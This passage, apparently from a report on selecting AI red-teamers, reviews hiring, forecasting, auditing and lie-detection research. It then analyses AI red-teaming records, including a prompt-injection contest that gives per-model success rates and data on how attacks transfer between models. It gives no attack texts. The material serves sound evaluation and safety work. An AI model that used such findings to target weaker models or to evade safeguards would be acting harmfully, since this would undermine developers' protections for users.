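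Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, illustrate a closely related score with the question of when one of them would finish his dissertation. He gives a 15 percent chance of finishing before the end of 2022. His Brier score will be 1.445 if he does and 0.045 if he doesn't. A crowd of experts puts the chance at 25 percent, so his expected Brier score is 0.25 × 1.445 + 0.75 × 0.045, or 0.395. For a yes-or-no question this simplifies to:

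expected score = 2 × (own forecast − crowd forecast)² + 2 × crowd forecast × (1 − crowd forecast)

The second part is the same for everyone, so only a person's distance from the crowd affects the ranking. Among 175 people who forecast 11 events, expected scores correlated with actual scores at 0.66. The correlation fell to 0.43 when the researchers used expected scores on some events to predict accuracy on the others.

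Most of the benefit came from avoiding people who make large mistakes. A single person with a good expected score was about as accurate as the average of a much larger random group. But Himmelstein and colleagues found that the scores were better at distinguishing among poor forecasters than among strong ones.

Crowd-based scores also underrate people who are right when the crowd is wrong. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 10 percent chance. Ana agrees, while Ben, who has noticed something the others missed, says 90 percent. If the crowd's estimate is treated as the true probability, Ana's expected score is 0.18 and Ben's is 1.46, where lower is better. If the event happens, their actual scores are 1.62 and 0.02. Most people who disagree this strongly with a crowd are wrong, which is why the method works on average. But if Ben regularly notices what others miss, adding more questions will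 not correct his crowd-based score.

A milder version of the problem affects the model that Setti and colleagues use for the Forecasting Proficiency Test. It gives the highest skill estimate to someone whose answers match the model's expected answers, which depend on what people typically said, rather than to someone who matched the outcome exactly. Setti and colleagues compare this to chess, where even the world's best player sometimes loses. The comparison is fair for forecasting, since an exact hit on next month's food prices is mostly luck. The same logic would be a mistake in red-teaming, because a flaw that only one person found is still a flaw, and the developer can check it by running the prompt again.

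For this reason, crowd-based scores seem a poor way to choose people to find faults. They may suit judgments that nobody can check quickly, such as how much harm an answer could do, but an employer should still look at the reasons behind an unusual answer before marking it down. If outcomes are available, a contribution score is better. It measures how much worse the crowd's forecast would be without a person, so it rewards useful disagreement, much like counting the faults a red-teamer finds that the rest of the team missed.

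People's behaviour can also indicate their skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that forecasters who changed their minds in small steps were more accurate than those who made large changes, with a correlation of 0.45. An employer could watch how a red-teamer reacts to a refusal, but would first have to learn which reactions are associated with success.

### What hiring research found

Employers have used short tests for a century, and psychologists have compared the scores with later job performance in many studies. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary ranked work samples and general ability tests among the best predictors of job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that most of the summary's estimates of predictive strength were too high. The table gives both sets of figures, taken from the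 same researchers' comparison in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023).

| Method | Correlation with job performance, 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Likely minimum in nine out of ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
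| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

A later estimate puts ability tests lower still, at 0.23.

The estimates fell mainly because earlier researchers had adjusted many of the correlations upwards by too much. Researchers make this adjustment because selection makes a good test look less predictive than it is. If the test scores of the people hired vary two-thirds as much as the applicants' scores, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.36. An adjustment this large is right for studies that tested applicants and followed those who were hired. But earlier researchers also applied it to studies of existing employees, which made up about 80 percent of the total. Employers had almost never chosen these people by the test being studied, so their scores varied nearly as much as applicants' scores.

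Critics reply that leaving out the correction for most studies makes ability tests look too weak, and that the new estimates don't account for job complexity. The second objection could matter for AI evaluation, which is complex work. But Sackett and colleagues report that many practitioners were relieved, because they had never managed to reproduce the old figures in their own companies.

These correlations are lower than the 0.7 for forecasting puzzles, but overall job performance, the outcome in the hiring studies, is harder to predict than accuracy on forecasting questions a few weeks later. It includes reliability, teamwork and whatever else a manager cares about. A one-hour red-teaming trial might likewise correlate at 0.7 with success in a longer trial but at only half that with the person's usefulness after a year.

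In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by the same guide. This costs little more than an unstructured interview and has about twice the validity. Its validity is also 0.09 higher than that of a work sample, which may seem odd given that pupils who described a science experiment ranked differently from those who carried it out. Interviews may pick up parts of the job that a short task leaves out. The difference is small compared with the variation between settings, so it isn't a reason to drop the work sample.

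Years of experience, the easiest thing to read off a CV, have almost no predictive validity. In forecasting research, Atanasov and Himmelstein similarly found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.01 with having an advanced degree and zero with people's ratings of their own expertise. Asking red-teamers to rate their own skill on an application form is therefore probably not useful.

Combining methods helps. Sackett and colleagues averaged the validity of every possible combination of five common methods, including ability tests and structured interviews, and got 0.47, only slightly below the 0.51 under the old figures. The choice of methods also affects who gets hired. White applicants score on average 0.79 standard deviations higher than Black applicants on ability tests but only 0.23 higher in structured interviews. A developer that wants a varied red team, as OpenAI's guidance recommends,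 therefore has a good reason not to rely on ability tests alone. Employment rules may also restrict their use.

Job knowledge tests and work samples suit people who already know the job, which is a drawback for red-teaming. A chemist who has never attacked a model may do badly on the first day and very well after a month. It may be fairer to give such people a structured interview about how they solved problems in their own field, then some training and a trial.

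### When the candidate can ask an AI

All these methods depend on candidates giving their own answers, but someone taking a test at home can now paste each puzzle into a chatbot. Forecasting questions offer little protection, since AI forecasters are nearly as accurate as the best human ones, according to *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its running comparison of forecasters.

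*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) disputes what the result means. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the market price. By August, 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had clearly beaten it. Superforecasters were among the few who came close. Employers have a problem under either interpretation, because candidates without any skill can score close to a superforecaster by using an AI that reasons well or by copying a market price. Copying works even better on a proxy score, where submitting the crowd's own forecast earns the best possible score.

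A few such candidates are enough to ruin a selection. Suppose 200 people take an unsupervised test for 20 jobs, and 20 of them use an AI that outscores everyone else. Those 20 get all the jobs, and if their own skill is average, the employer does no better than choosing at random. If only ten do this, the other ten jobs go to the best of the honest candidates. With a test whose correlation with skill is 0.7, the people hired are then about 0.71 standard deviations above the mean in skill on average, compared with about 1.23 if everyone is honest.

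Even if everyone uses the same AI, such a test may reveal little because of the "AI floor" that Peh, Dodgson and colleagues define. If the AI alone solves 90 percent of the puzzles and a candidate working with it solves 95 percent, each puzzle gives only about 5 percent of the information it otherwise would, so the employer would need 19 times as many puzzles to learn the same amount.

The validity figures for hiring can't show how serious the problem is in practice, because they come from older methods and mostly from before candidates had capable chatbots. Sackett and colleagues were still waiting for comparable evidence on newer, AI-based assessments. The Forecasting Proficiency Test's data date from 2024, when AI models were much weaker. Either set of results may no longer hold for a test taken at home.

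Supervision is the simplest fix. An employer could let everyone take the long test at home and then give the finalists the 17-minute set of puzzles in person. A large drop in score would justify further testing but wouldn't prove cheating, since some of the drop will be regression to the mean.

Banning AI would make less sense for the red-teaming tasks, because red-teamers use AI tools on the job. The employer should instead give every candidate the same model and budget, and choose targets that the model can't break alone. It can also keep the full log of each attack to see whether a candidate changed course after a failure or just ran the tool again. Logs from a trial at home can't prove who was typing, so the employer should supervise at least one session.

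## Differences between individual auditors and inspectors

Financial auditors, usability evaluators and security reviewers look for faults in other people's work, as red-teamers do, so they may be a better guide to red-teaming than forecasters, who predict events. Researchers have shown convincingly that professionals who examine the same material find different things. They have checked much less often whether the person who does best one time also does best the next, which is what an employer needs to know.

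### Auditors given the same task

A financial auditor checks whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its business. Around 1980, researchers began giving the same exercises to auditors with different amounts of experience. The more experienced auditors often did no better, although the researchers had expected them to. *The Effect of Experience on the Auditor's Organization and Amount of Knowledge* (1992) reported that researchers had still not found a consistent link between experience and performance.

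Bonner and Lewis (1990) argued that auditors perform particular tasks by combining innate ability with knowledge gained from particular experiences and training. Years in the job are only a rough measure of either. To test this, they gave auditors several audit tasks and measured various kinds of knowledge and ability. More experienced auditors did better on average, but knowledge and ability explained the differences between individuals better than experience did. The experienced auditors' advantage also depends on what counts as a good answer, which Bonner and Lewis had to decide for themselves.

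Experience can help on average and still be a poor way to choose between two people. Suppose experience has a correlation of 0.5 with knowledge, knowledge has a correlation of 0.5 with performance, and experience helps only by adding knowledge. The correlation between experience and performance is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If all three follow a normal curve, the more experienced of two auditors will do the task better in about 58 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent if experience made no difference.

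The link between experience and performance is weaker still when the experience was in a different task. An auditor can spend ten years checking banks and never see a case of inventory fraud. Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, found that knowledge of the specific task helped experienced auditors on one of two tasks. An employer hiring red-teamers should therefore ask what a candidate has attacked, and how often, before giving weight to fifteen years in computer security.

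### Auditors judged by their clients' accounts

Short written exercises show what auditors can do in a test, but to see how they perform on the job, researchers have to use companies' published accounts. For a long time, researchers could compare only audit firms or their local offices. China is unusually good for studying individual auditors because two auditors sign each listed company's audit report by name. *Do individual auditors affect audit quality?* (Gul, Wu and Yang, 2013) used these names to follow about 800 auditors.

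Researchers can't directly observe the errors an auditor missed, so they look for signs of them. A company may have to correct its accounts later, or investigators may find serious weaknesses in financial controls that the auditor had passed. Another common sign is unusually large discretionary accruals. Accruals are income or costs recorded before any cash changes hands, and the discretionary part is whatever a statistical model can't explain by the company's normal business. A large discretionary part suggests that managers may be making their results look better than they are and that the auditor let them.

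The auditor is only one reason why a company's accounts are good or bad. Archival studies of this kind typically try to separate the reasons with a model such as:

quality of a client's accounts in one year = client effect + year effect + auditor effect + error

Researchers can separate an auditor's effect from the client's when companies change auditors. Suppose Ben audits a company for three years and then Ana takes over. If the accounts improve when Ana arrives, and the same happens at other companies she starts auditing, she is probably part of the reason. Companies that keep one auditor throughout don't help, because the auditor effect and the client effect always appear together.

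The main weakness is that firms don't assign auditors at random. A firm may send its most careful auditor to its riskiest clients, whose accounts contain more errors than average however good the audit is, so the careful auditor looks careless. The client effect corrects for this if the client is always risky, but not if the firm assigns that auditor because the client has just got into trouble. A company that wants to exaggerate its profits may also look for a lenient auditor. Testing institutes will have the same problem if they judge red-teamers by their past projects, since the best people may get the models that are hardest to break and report the fewest failures.

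Gul and colleagues found significant differences in audit quality between individual auditors. Education, experience at one of the big international firms, rank and political affiliation explained part of these differences. Wu notes in a Chinese University of Hong Kong article that audit firms' own quality controls constrain what individual auditors do. Auditors may therefore differ more in skill than their finished audits show, because colleagues catch some of the weaker auditors' mistakes.

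It is much easier to show that auditors differ than to show which ones are good. If the true differences between auditors have a standard deviation of 1, and luck in one client's accounts for one year has a standard deviation of 3, one year with one client has a reliability of 0.10. With six such results for each of 800 auditors, a researcher could be almost certain that auditors differ, but each auditor's average would have a reliability of only 0.40. Reaching 0.80 would take 36 results, or twelve years for an auditor with three clients. Even that is optimistic, because results from the same client in different years are not independent.

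An effect attributed to one signing auditor may actually come from the more senior person who signed with them, or from the team that did the work. *What determines auditors' career outcomes* reports that more than 60 percent of the signing auditors in its Chinese sample were not partners in their firms. No statistical method can separate the effects of two people who always sign together.

There is some evidence that individual auditors behave consistently across clients. In 2015, Robert Knechel, Ann Vanstraelen and Mikko Zerni reported that Swedish audit partners who had been too lenient or too harsh in their reports tended to remain so, and to treat their other clients the same way. This is encouraging because the pattern held over repeated decisions about different companies. But leniency is partly temperament, and its stability doesn't show that the ability to find errors is also stable.

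Experience looks more valuable in these studies than in the exercises. Clients of more experienced lead auditors have smaller discretionary accruals and pay more for the audit. In the United States, *Individual Auditor Turnover and Audit Quality* used the résumés of over 65,000 auditors to compare offices. Where more auditors left, clients were more likely to have to restate their annual reports, and the office was more likely to miss serious weaknesses in their financial controls. Most of the effect came from losing people with four to eight years' experience. The result held when the researchers isolated departures caused by outside job opportunities, so it probably doesn't just reflect people leaving bad offices.

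The damage was greater where the firm had audited the client for a long time. This suggests that the people who left took with them knowledge of particular clients that would have been little use to a new employer. Likewise, a red-teamer who has spent years on one company's models may be hard for that company to replace but only average at attacking another company's.

### Usability evaluators who watch the same videos

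Usability evaluators look for parts of a website or program that will confuse users. Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich, who pioneered one popular method, reported in 1990 that people working alone found only 20 to 51 percent of the problems in the interfaces they examined. The pooled lists of three to five people covered many more of the problems.

Later researchers focused on how little those lists overlap. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped test sessions, and together they found 93 problems. Of these, 20 percent were found by all four evaluators and 46 percent by only one. When each evaluator picked the ten most severe problems, no problem appeared on all four lists.

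*The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2001) reviewed eleven studies of three methods. In one, the evaluator steps through a task as a new user would; in another, the evaluator checks the design against a list of principles; and in the third, users think aloud as they work. With all three methods, different evaluators found markedly different problems. This was true of both novice and experienced evaluators, and of both severe and cosmetic problems. Agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5 to 65 percent, according to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*.

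These figures are often taken to mean that some evaluators are much better than others, but they don't show that. Agreement here is the number of problems both people found, divided by the number that at least one of them found. If two people are equally good and each has the same independent chance p of spotting any problem, then on average:

agreement = p² / [1 − (1 − p)²] = p / (2 − p)

If two equally skilled people each independently find half of the problems, they will both find only a third of the problems that either one finds. Agreement ranged from 5 to 65 percent across studies, and equally skilled pairs could produce that range if each person found about 10 percent of the problems in the study with the lowest agreement and 79 percent in the study with the highest.

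The four evaluators' results show that some problems are far easier to see than others. If a coin toss had decided whether each evaluator found each problem, about 7 percent of the problems on the combined list would have been found by all four and 27 percent by exactly one. The actual figures were 20 and 46 percent. Some problems were probably obvious and many obscure, although one unusually thorough evaluator could also have increased the number that only one person found.

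The same pattern limits what extra people can add. If each evaluator independently finds 35 percent of the problems, k people together find a share of 1 − 0.65^k, which is 88 percent for five people. If many of the problems are obscure, the true figure will be lower, and the organiser can't easily tell by how much, because nobody has a list of the problems everyone missed.

The effect persists among experienced professionals. For *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) recruited 19 experienced usability professionals. Nine of them analysed recordings of moderated test sessions, and on average each reported 33 percent of the problems that the nine reported between them. This is lower than the share for the four evaluators, who must each have found about half of their combined list, but nine people produce a longer list than four, so each person's share is naturally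 smaller. A red-teamer's share of all the faults found also depends on how many colleagues were looking.

Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring, because someone has to decide whether "couldn't find the button" and "didn't understand the menu" describe the same problem. People disagree fundamentally about this, whether they match the reports alone, in teams or as independent experts. An employer who rewards red-teamers for faults that nobody else found therefore needs to set the matching rules before the trial. Otherwise, a candidate may get credit for a new fault by describing an old one in unusual words.

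None of this shows whether the same evaluators would do best a second time. The other ten professionals in the 2014 study analysed sessions without a moderator, so nobody analysed both moderated and unmoderated sessions. A study could easily have the same dozen people evaluate two unrelated products and compare their rankings. The result would be more useful to an employer than another measurement of how little evaluators' lists overlap.

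### Security reviewers and known faults

Scoring is much simpler when the organiser already knows where the faults are. Researchers hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types (cross-site scripting, cross-site request forgery and SQL injection). None found all seven, and developers with more experience were not necessarily more accurate or effective.

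That finding about experience is weaker than it sounds. Suppose each vulnerability is as informative as a task in the invented trial, with a reliability of 0.15. Seven together would then have a reliability of 0.55, so almost half of the variation in scores would be luck. If experience had a correlation of 0.4 with true skill, its correlation with these scores would be only about 0.3. In a study of 30 people, a correlation that small would miss the usual threshold for statistical significance nearly two times in three. Experience may therefore matter moderately for code review even though this study didn't detect it.

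Developers who found more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones. Some were probably quicker than others to report anything suspicious. Suppose Ana reports twelve vulnerabilities, four of them real, and Ben reports three, all real. Ana scores higher if the employer counts only real vulnerabilities, but somebody has to check her eight false alarms. Ben might have found a fourth if he had reported things he was less sure of. The employer can't tell who is more skilled without comparing them when both are equally willing to report. It can ask candidates to rank their reports by confidence, then compare the top three from each.

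People also miss faults they are able to find. In an online experiment with 146 participants, most of them software developers, some reviewed code that failed to check user input. They noticed the fault much more often when it was obvious how an attacker could exploit it. More of them found it when they reviewed the code again after a prompt about the problem, though many still missed it. Security awareness and frequent practice at code review also seemed to help.

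A trial that names the type of fault therefore mainly measures whether candidates recognise it when they look for it, while a trial that just asks them to find whatever is wrong also measures whether they think to look. Much of red-teaming is deciding where to look, so a trial should include at least one task without hints. The second review in this experiment isn't a retest of skill, since people were looking at the same code with extra help.

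An employer could set up a similar trial for red-teamers by giving them a system with planted or already known flaws. Known flaws make exact scoring possible, but a candidate could find a real flaw that isn't on the list. The employer should check reports of unlisted flaws by hand, because counting them as false alarms would penalise the candidates it most wants to find.

### The lie-detection dispute

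In 2004 the psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman described a small number of people they called "wizards", who seemed extraordinarily good at detecting lies. Their work became a warning to anyone who tests thousands of people to find a few exceptional ones, though the case against it isn't as simple as critics sometimes suggest.

To qualify as an expert, a person had to score at least 80 percent on two of three videotaped tests, according to *Is Le Mot Juste?* (O'Sullivan, 2013). Average scores on these tests are close to 50 percent, the score expected from guessing. The project had found 50 such experts by the time O'Sullivan wrote the chapter.

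Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal replied in 2007 that chance could explain the results. If each test has ten clips, someone who guesses has about a 5.5 percent chance of getting at least eight right, and about a 0.9 percent chance of doing so on at least two of three tests. Among 10,000 people who guess on all three tests, about 86 will qualify as wizards. If only those who get nine or ten right on the first test may take the other two, the number drops to about 11. Interpreting a figure such as 50 therefore requires knowing how many people started and how the organisers screened them.

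O'Sullivan answered that the project had tested thousands of college students using the same criterion and found no experts among them. If 2,000 students had guessed on all three tests, about 17 should have qualified by luck. Either the students faced a tougher screen than the one in this calculation, or fewer people qualify by luck than the calculation suggests. In the second case, the experts from other occupations are harder to dismiss as lucky guessers.

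She also reported how two groups of these experts did on each kind of lie.

| Experts | People | Lies about opinions | Lies about a theft | Lies about feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police professionals | 18 | 88% | 88% | 69% |
| Therapists and psychologists | 10 | 89% | 61% | 82% |

The high scores in this table prove little, because people had to score high on two tests to be in it. The lower scores are more informative, because someone who qualified by guessing would average only about 50 percent on the remaining test. The police averaged 69 percent on lies about feelings, which is hard to explain by guessing alone, even if a few of them needed that test to qualify. The therapists' 61 percent is less convincing because there were only ten of them. It is at least plausible that police officers learn to recognise lies about crime and therapists learn to recognise lies about emotions.

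The next step is to retest the top scorers with new material. Another researcher did this with students and law-enforcement staff, who judged videotaped statements by paroled felons. Two correctional officers stood out, scoring over 80 percent in the first assessment and 90 percent in the second. Their second scores are much better evidence than their first, because the researcher chose the two officers before seeing them. But there were only two of them, and they were judging the kind of person they worked with every day.

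Ordinary people differ very little in their skill at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo combined 247 samples in a 2008 meta-analysis and corrected for the luck in each person's score. The table gives their reliability estimates from two methods, as reported by Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018) in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*.

| What differs between people | Reliability, first method | Reliability, second method |
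|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at telling lies from truth | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Tendency to believe others | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| How easy a speaker is to read | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| How honest a speaker seems | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The Spearman–Brown formula implies that a typical lie-detection test would have to be 14 to 27 times as long to rank people's accuracy with a reliability of 0.80. The same test measures people's tendency to trust much more reliably. Someone who believes every speaker is right about all the honest ones and wrong about all the liars, so they score 50 percent when half the speakers are lying. If a test counted only the liars caught, suspicious people would consistently outscore trusting ones, and the organiser might well mistake their suspicion for skill because the same result would recur on the next test.

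Law and colleagues tested whether words were hiding differences in people's ability to read faces and voices. They asked 126 psychology students in Australia to judge German speakers, whom almost none of them could understand, and then ran a similar test on 117 native German speakers. They found no individual differences in accuracy in either study. The Australian test used only twelve clips, so it could easily have missed small differences, but it should have detected large ones.

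O'Sullivan objects that most lie-detection research asked students to judge trivial lies, which may contain no clues for even the best judge to find. She attributes the average accuracy of about 54 percent, across more than 20,000 people, to poor test material as well as poor judges. Her objection is fair, and it also applies to red-teaming trials against a model that nobody can break. But an employer who used one of these lie-detection tests to choose interrogators would still have been choosing largely at random.

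Fault-finding is probably easier to measure than lie detection. A developer can confirm a fault by rerunning the prompt or exploiting the vulnerability, and the person who found it usually knows at once that the attack worked. People seldom learn whether a stranger lied to them, so they have little chance to improve. Raters who never learn which of their judgments of AI outputs were right are in a similar position, and their skill may also be hard to measure.

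### What experience, certificates and confidence are worth

Experience is useful for choosing between a beginner and a professional, but it is a weak signal among professionals. The auditing exercises and the code-review experiment agree with the hiring research, in which years of experience had a correlation of only 0.07 with job performance. Experience looks more useful in the audit records, but these compare the results of real audits, where senior people also have better teams and know their clients.

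Experience can also change people's habits without making them more accurate. O'Sullivan cites research showing that police officers tend to presume the people they interview are lying, even after being told otherwise. An experienced red-teamer may similarly be quick to call an odd answer dangerous. This would look like vigilance in an interview, and the employer could tell the difference only by giving candidates harmless outputs as well as harmful ones.

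Recent practice at the same task seems more worth asking about than years in the profession. An employer could ask what kinds of systems the candidate has attacked in the past year, how many attempts they made and what they found. Candidates can exaggerate, so the answers are more useful for deciding whom to test than whom to hire.

A certificate shows that somebody once met a minimum standard, so it can't distinguish between the people who hold it. Chinese auditors have to qualify as accountants before they can sign an audit report, yet Gul and colleagues still found significant differences between them. AI models also change so quickly that a red-teaming exam based on last year's attacks may mostly reward people for remembering them. It would make sense to require a certificate for work where mistakes are dangerous, such as handling information about pathogens, but not to use it to rank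 applicants.

General self-confidence is an even weaker guide to skill. Fernandes, Jonauskaite and colleagues (2023) point out in *Individual differences in self-reported lie detection abilities* that people report being able to detect lies, although groups do no better than guessing. Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise were no better a guide to their accuracy.

Confidence in a particular finding may be more useful, because an employer can check it. Candidates could estimate the probability that an independent reviewer will confirm each fault they report, and the employer can grade these estimates with a Brier score. Someone who says 90 percent and is right half the time will waste a lot of reviewers' time, however many faults they find. The score takes no extra testing time, but with a dozen reports per person it will be as noisy as any other short test. The employer should repeat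 the test on a second system before relying on the score.

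## What AI red-teaming records show about individuals

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first large public records of human red-teaming. Over eight months, 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. The models they attacked are long obsolete, but the record is still useful because Anthropic, which ran the project, published the attempts with an anonymous number for each worker, so anyone can follow one person across attempts.

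About 50 of the workers made roughly 80 percent of the attempts, or about 620 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. Those 50 did more, but they weren't necessarily more talented. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, regardless of how good their attacks were, so working quickly paid best. Some reused a template and changed a word or two each time. Anthropic may also have offered some people more work than others. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which covers related data collection at the company, mentions about 30 "select" workers who regularly received high-priority tasks, while the rest got red-teaming tasks less regularly.

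### Estimating each person's effectiveness

Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how effective each worker was, apart from how much they did. They assigned workers to AI models at random without telling them which one they were attacking, and a separate AI model scored how harmless each reply was. They then fitted a mixed model, a regression that gives each person their own baseline:

lowest harmlessness score in a conversation = average + effect of the AI model attacked + effect of the harm intended + effect of the recruitment platform + person effect + error

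Someone with a strongly negative person effect got worse behaviour out of comparable models than other people did. The method pulls the estimates for people with few attempts toward the average, much like the formula that put Carla ahead of Ana. Some workers were particularly effective by this measure and others were not.

This is good evidence that red-teamers differ, but Ganguli and colleagues used the person effects mainly to check that their comparison of AI models was fair. An employer would want to know how many attempts it takes to identify the effective people. Comparing two halves of each person's attempts, as the forecasting studies did, could give a rough answer. The public data are sufficient for this comparison, but nobody seems to have published one.

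A split-half check should keep all uses of one template in the same half, or the halves will agree simply because they contain the same attack. The data don't include dates, so the split would have to be random, and the forecasting results suggest that random halves overstate how well early scores predict later ones. The check would also be much more precise for busy workers. If a single attack had a reliability of 0.05, the score from half of a busy worker's attempts would have a reliability of 0.94, compared with 0.42 for a typical other worker. Workers rated their own success, so using those ratings would make generous self-raters look effective, but independent reviewers often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded.

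Crowdworkers missed a lot, even in 38,961 attempts. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found successful kinds of attack that don't appear in the data. Ganguli and colleagues also saw no attempts to make the models write harmful code, although the models had learned some programming. The staff knew the models well, so comparing them with crowdworkers is hardly fair, but their findings show that a few well-informed people can find attacks that hundreds of others miss.

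### Skill, effort and copying

A more recent competition shows a similar concentration. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes. An indirect prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3 percent) succeeded.

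The top 50 participants made about 88 percent of the attempts and had about 88 percent of the successes. If the top 50 by attempts and the top 50 by successes are mostly the same people, their average success rate was about the same as everyone else's, and they had more successes because they made more attempts. A high leaderboard rank would then not necessarily indicate greater skill.

The top 50 red-teamers were not necessarily ordinary, because they may have attacked harder models. Participants chose their own targets, and success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers hid the models' names, but someone who has made thousands of attempts can probably tell which targets are easy.

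The best sign of individual talent in this contest is who wrote the most reusable attacks. In a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical texts that worked in at least three scenarios. Four people each wrote a whole family, and nine people contributed to the fifth. The largest family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

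The search method partly explains why so few people were responsible, since nearly identical texts usually have the same author. The breadth of the largest family is better evidence of skill, but an employer would still want to know how many attempts its author made, because someone who tries 5,000 times has far more chances to find a reusable attack than someone who tries 50.

Totals like these don't separate skill from effort or copying, which here means reusing any idea that already works, including one's own. The table gives an invented example.

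| | Attempts | Successes | Different ideas behind the successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 1,000 | 30 | 10 |
| Carla | 100 | 20 | 1 |

Ben has the most successes, Carla the highest success rate, and Ana the most new ideas per attempt. Giving everyone the same number of attempts removes Ben's advantage, and counting each idea only once removes Carla's. The employer should still credit effort but measure it separately, for example by leaving a target open for a week and seeing who keeps working on it.

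Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates of attacks aimed at the same model in the same scenario, but kept slightly altered copies. Successes against several models began to accumulate faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an approach that worked and were reusing it. A participant can therefore get many successes from one good idea, which can look like sustained skill.

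Luck also makes the results harder to interpret, because the contest ran each attack only once. When the researchers later reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. A trial organiser could rerun each successful attack several times and score the share of reruns that work. This would take more computing time but no more of the candidate's time.

The contest also provides a measure that most trials ignore, the share of a participant's submissions that pass judging. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it, and about 13 percent of the 67,634 submissions passed. A candidate whose submissions mostly pass is good at recognising a real failure, which may matter as much as producing one when somebody has to read all the reports.

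### How many attempts a fair comparison takes

Suppose Ana's long-run success rate is 6 percent and Ben's is 2 percent. An employer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if they are really equal. The standard approximation for comparing two success rates, p and q, is:

attempts per person = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

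The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent and the 0.84 from the 80 percent. Telling Ana and Ben apart takes about 370 independent attempts each, even though Ana is three times as successful as Ben. If their rates were 60 and 20 percent, which is the same ratio, about 20 attempts each would be enough. Low success rates require more attempts because most attempts fail for both people and so provide little evidence about who is better.

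Participants outside the top 50 in the injection contest averaged about 79 attempts. With that many attempts each, Ben would tie or beat Ana about 13 percent of the time. The busiest 50 averaged almost 4,800 attempts, which would be plenty to tell Ana and Ben apart if the attempts were independent and the targets were the same.

Records on Crucible, a public website of AI hacking puzzles, are usually much shorter. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Mulla, Dawson and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users over 400 days. Just under 2 percent of attempts succeeded. The median user made 18 attempts, while the busiest made 37,698. In 18 attempts, someone with Ben's success rate has a 70 percent chance of solving nothing, and someone with Ana's has a 33 percent chance. So the 41 percent of Crucible users who solved nothing probably include some good red-teamers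 who stopped early.

Successful users are just as hard to judge. People made an average of 32 attempts at each puzzle they tried. At the overall success rate, 32 attempts give about a 47 percent chance of solving a puzzle, and users solved 49 percent of the puzzles they tried. The close match is partly a coincidence, because the success rate per attempt ranged from 28 percent on the easiest puzzle to 0.03 percent on the hardest. Still, someone of ordinary ability can solve half the puzzles they try if they are willing to make 32 attempts at each.

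Making 370 attempts would take one or two weeks of full-time work. Ganguli's crowdworkers could finish at least ten conversations an hour, so they would need up to 37 hours. People who attack more carefully would need longer. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 participants spent about 45 minutes each and averaged 4.1 attempts. At that pace, 370 attempts would take 68 hours. The participants found the work mentally demanding, so a longer trial would partly measure who copes best with fatigue.

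Even these estimates hold only if every attempt is independent. If people work in batches of m similar attempts, and results within a batch have a correlation of c, the number of attempts needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × c. With batches of ten and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 3.7, so the 370 attempts become nearly 1,400.

Easier targets also reduce the number, but they may select the wrong people. Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had worked on one model against all the others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, worked on other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much easier target, worked on Opus. A trial against weak models could favour people who know tricks that fail on the models the employer cares about. A reasonable compromise is to use targets of medium difficulty for most of the trial,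 then give the finalists a hard one and score how close they get.

### Contests as hiring tests

At least one organiser has used a public contest to choose red-teamers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 online exercise linked to NIST, the US standards agency, in which 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant make factual errors and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then picked from the 30 highest scorers to form the team for an in-person exercise at a security conference. That team attacked different systems, including office software and a video generator.

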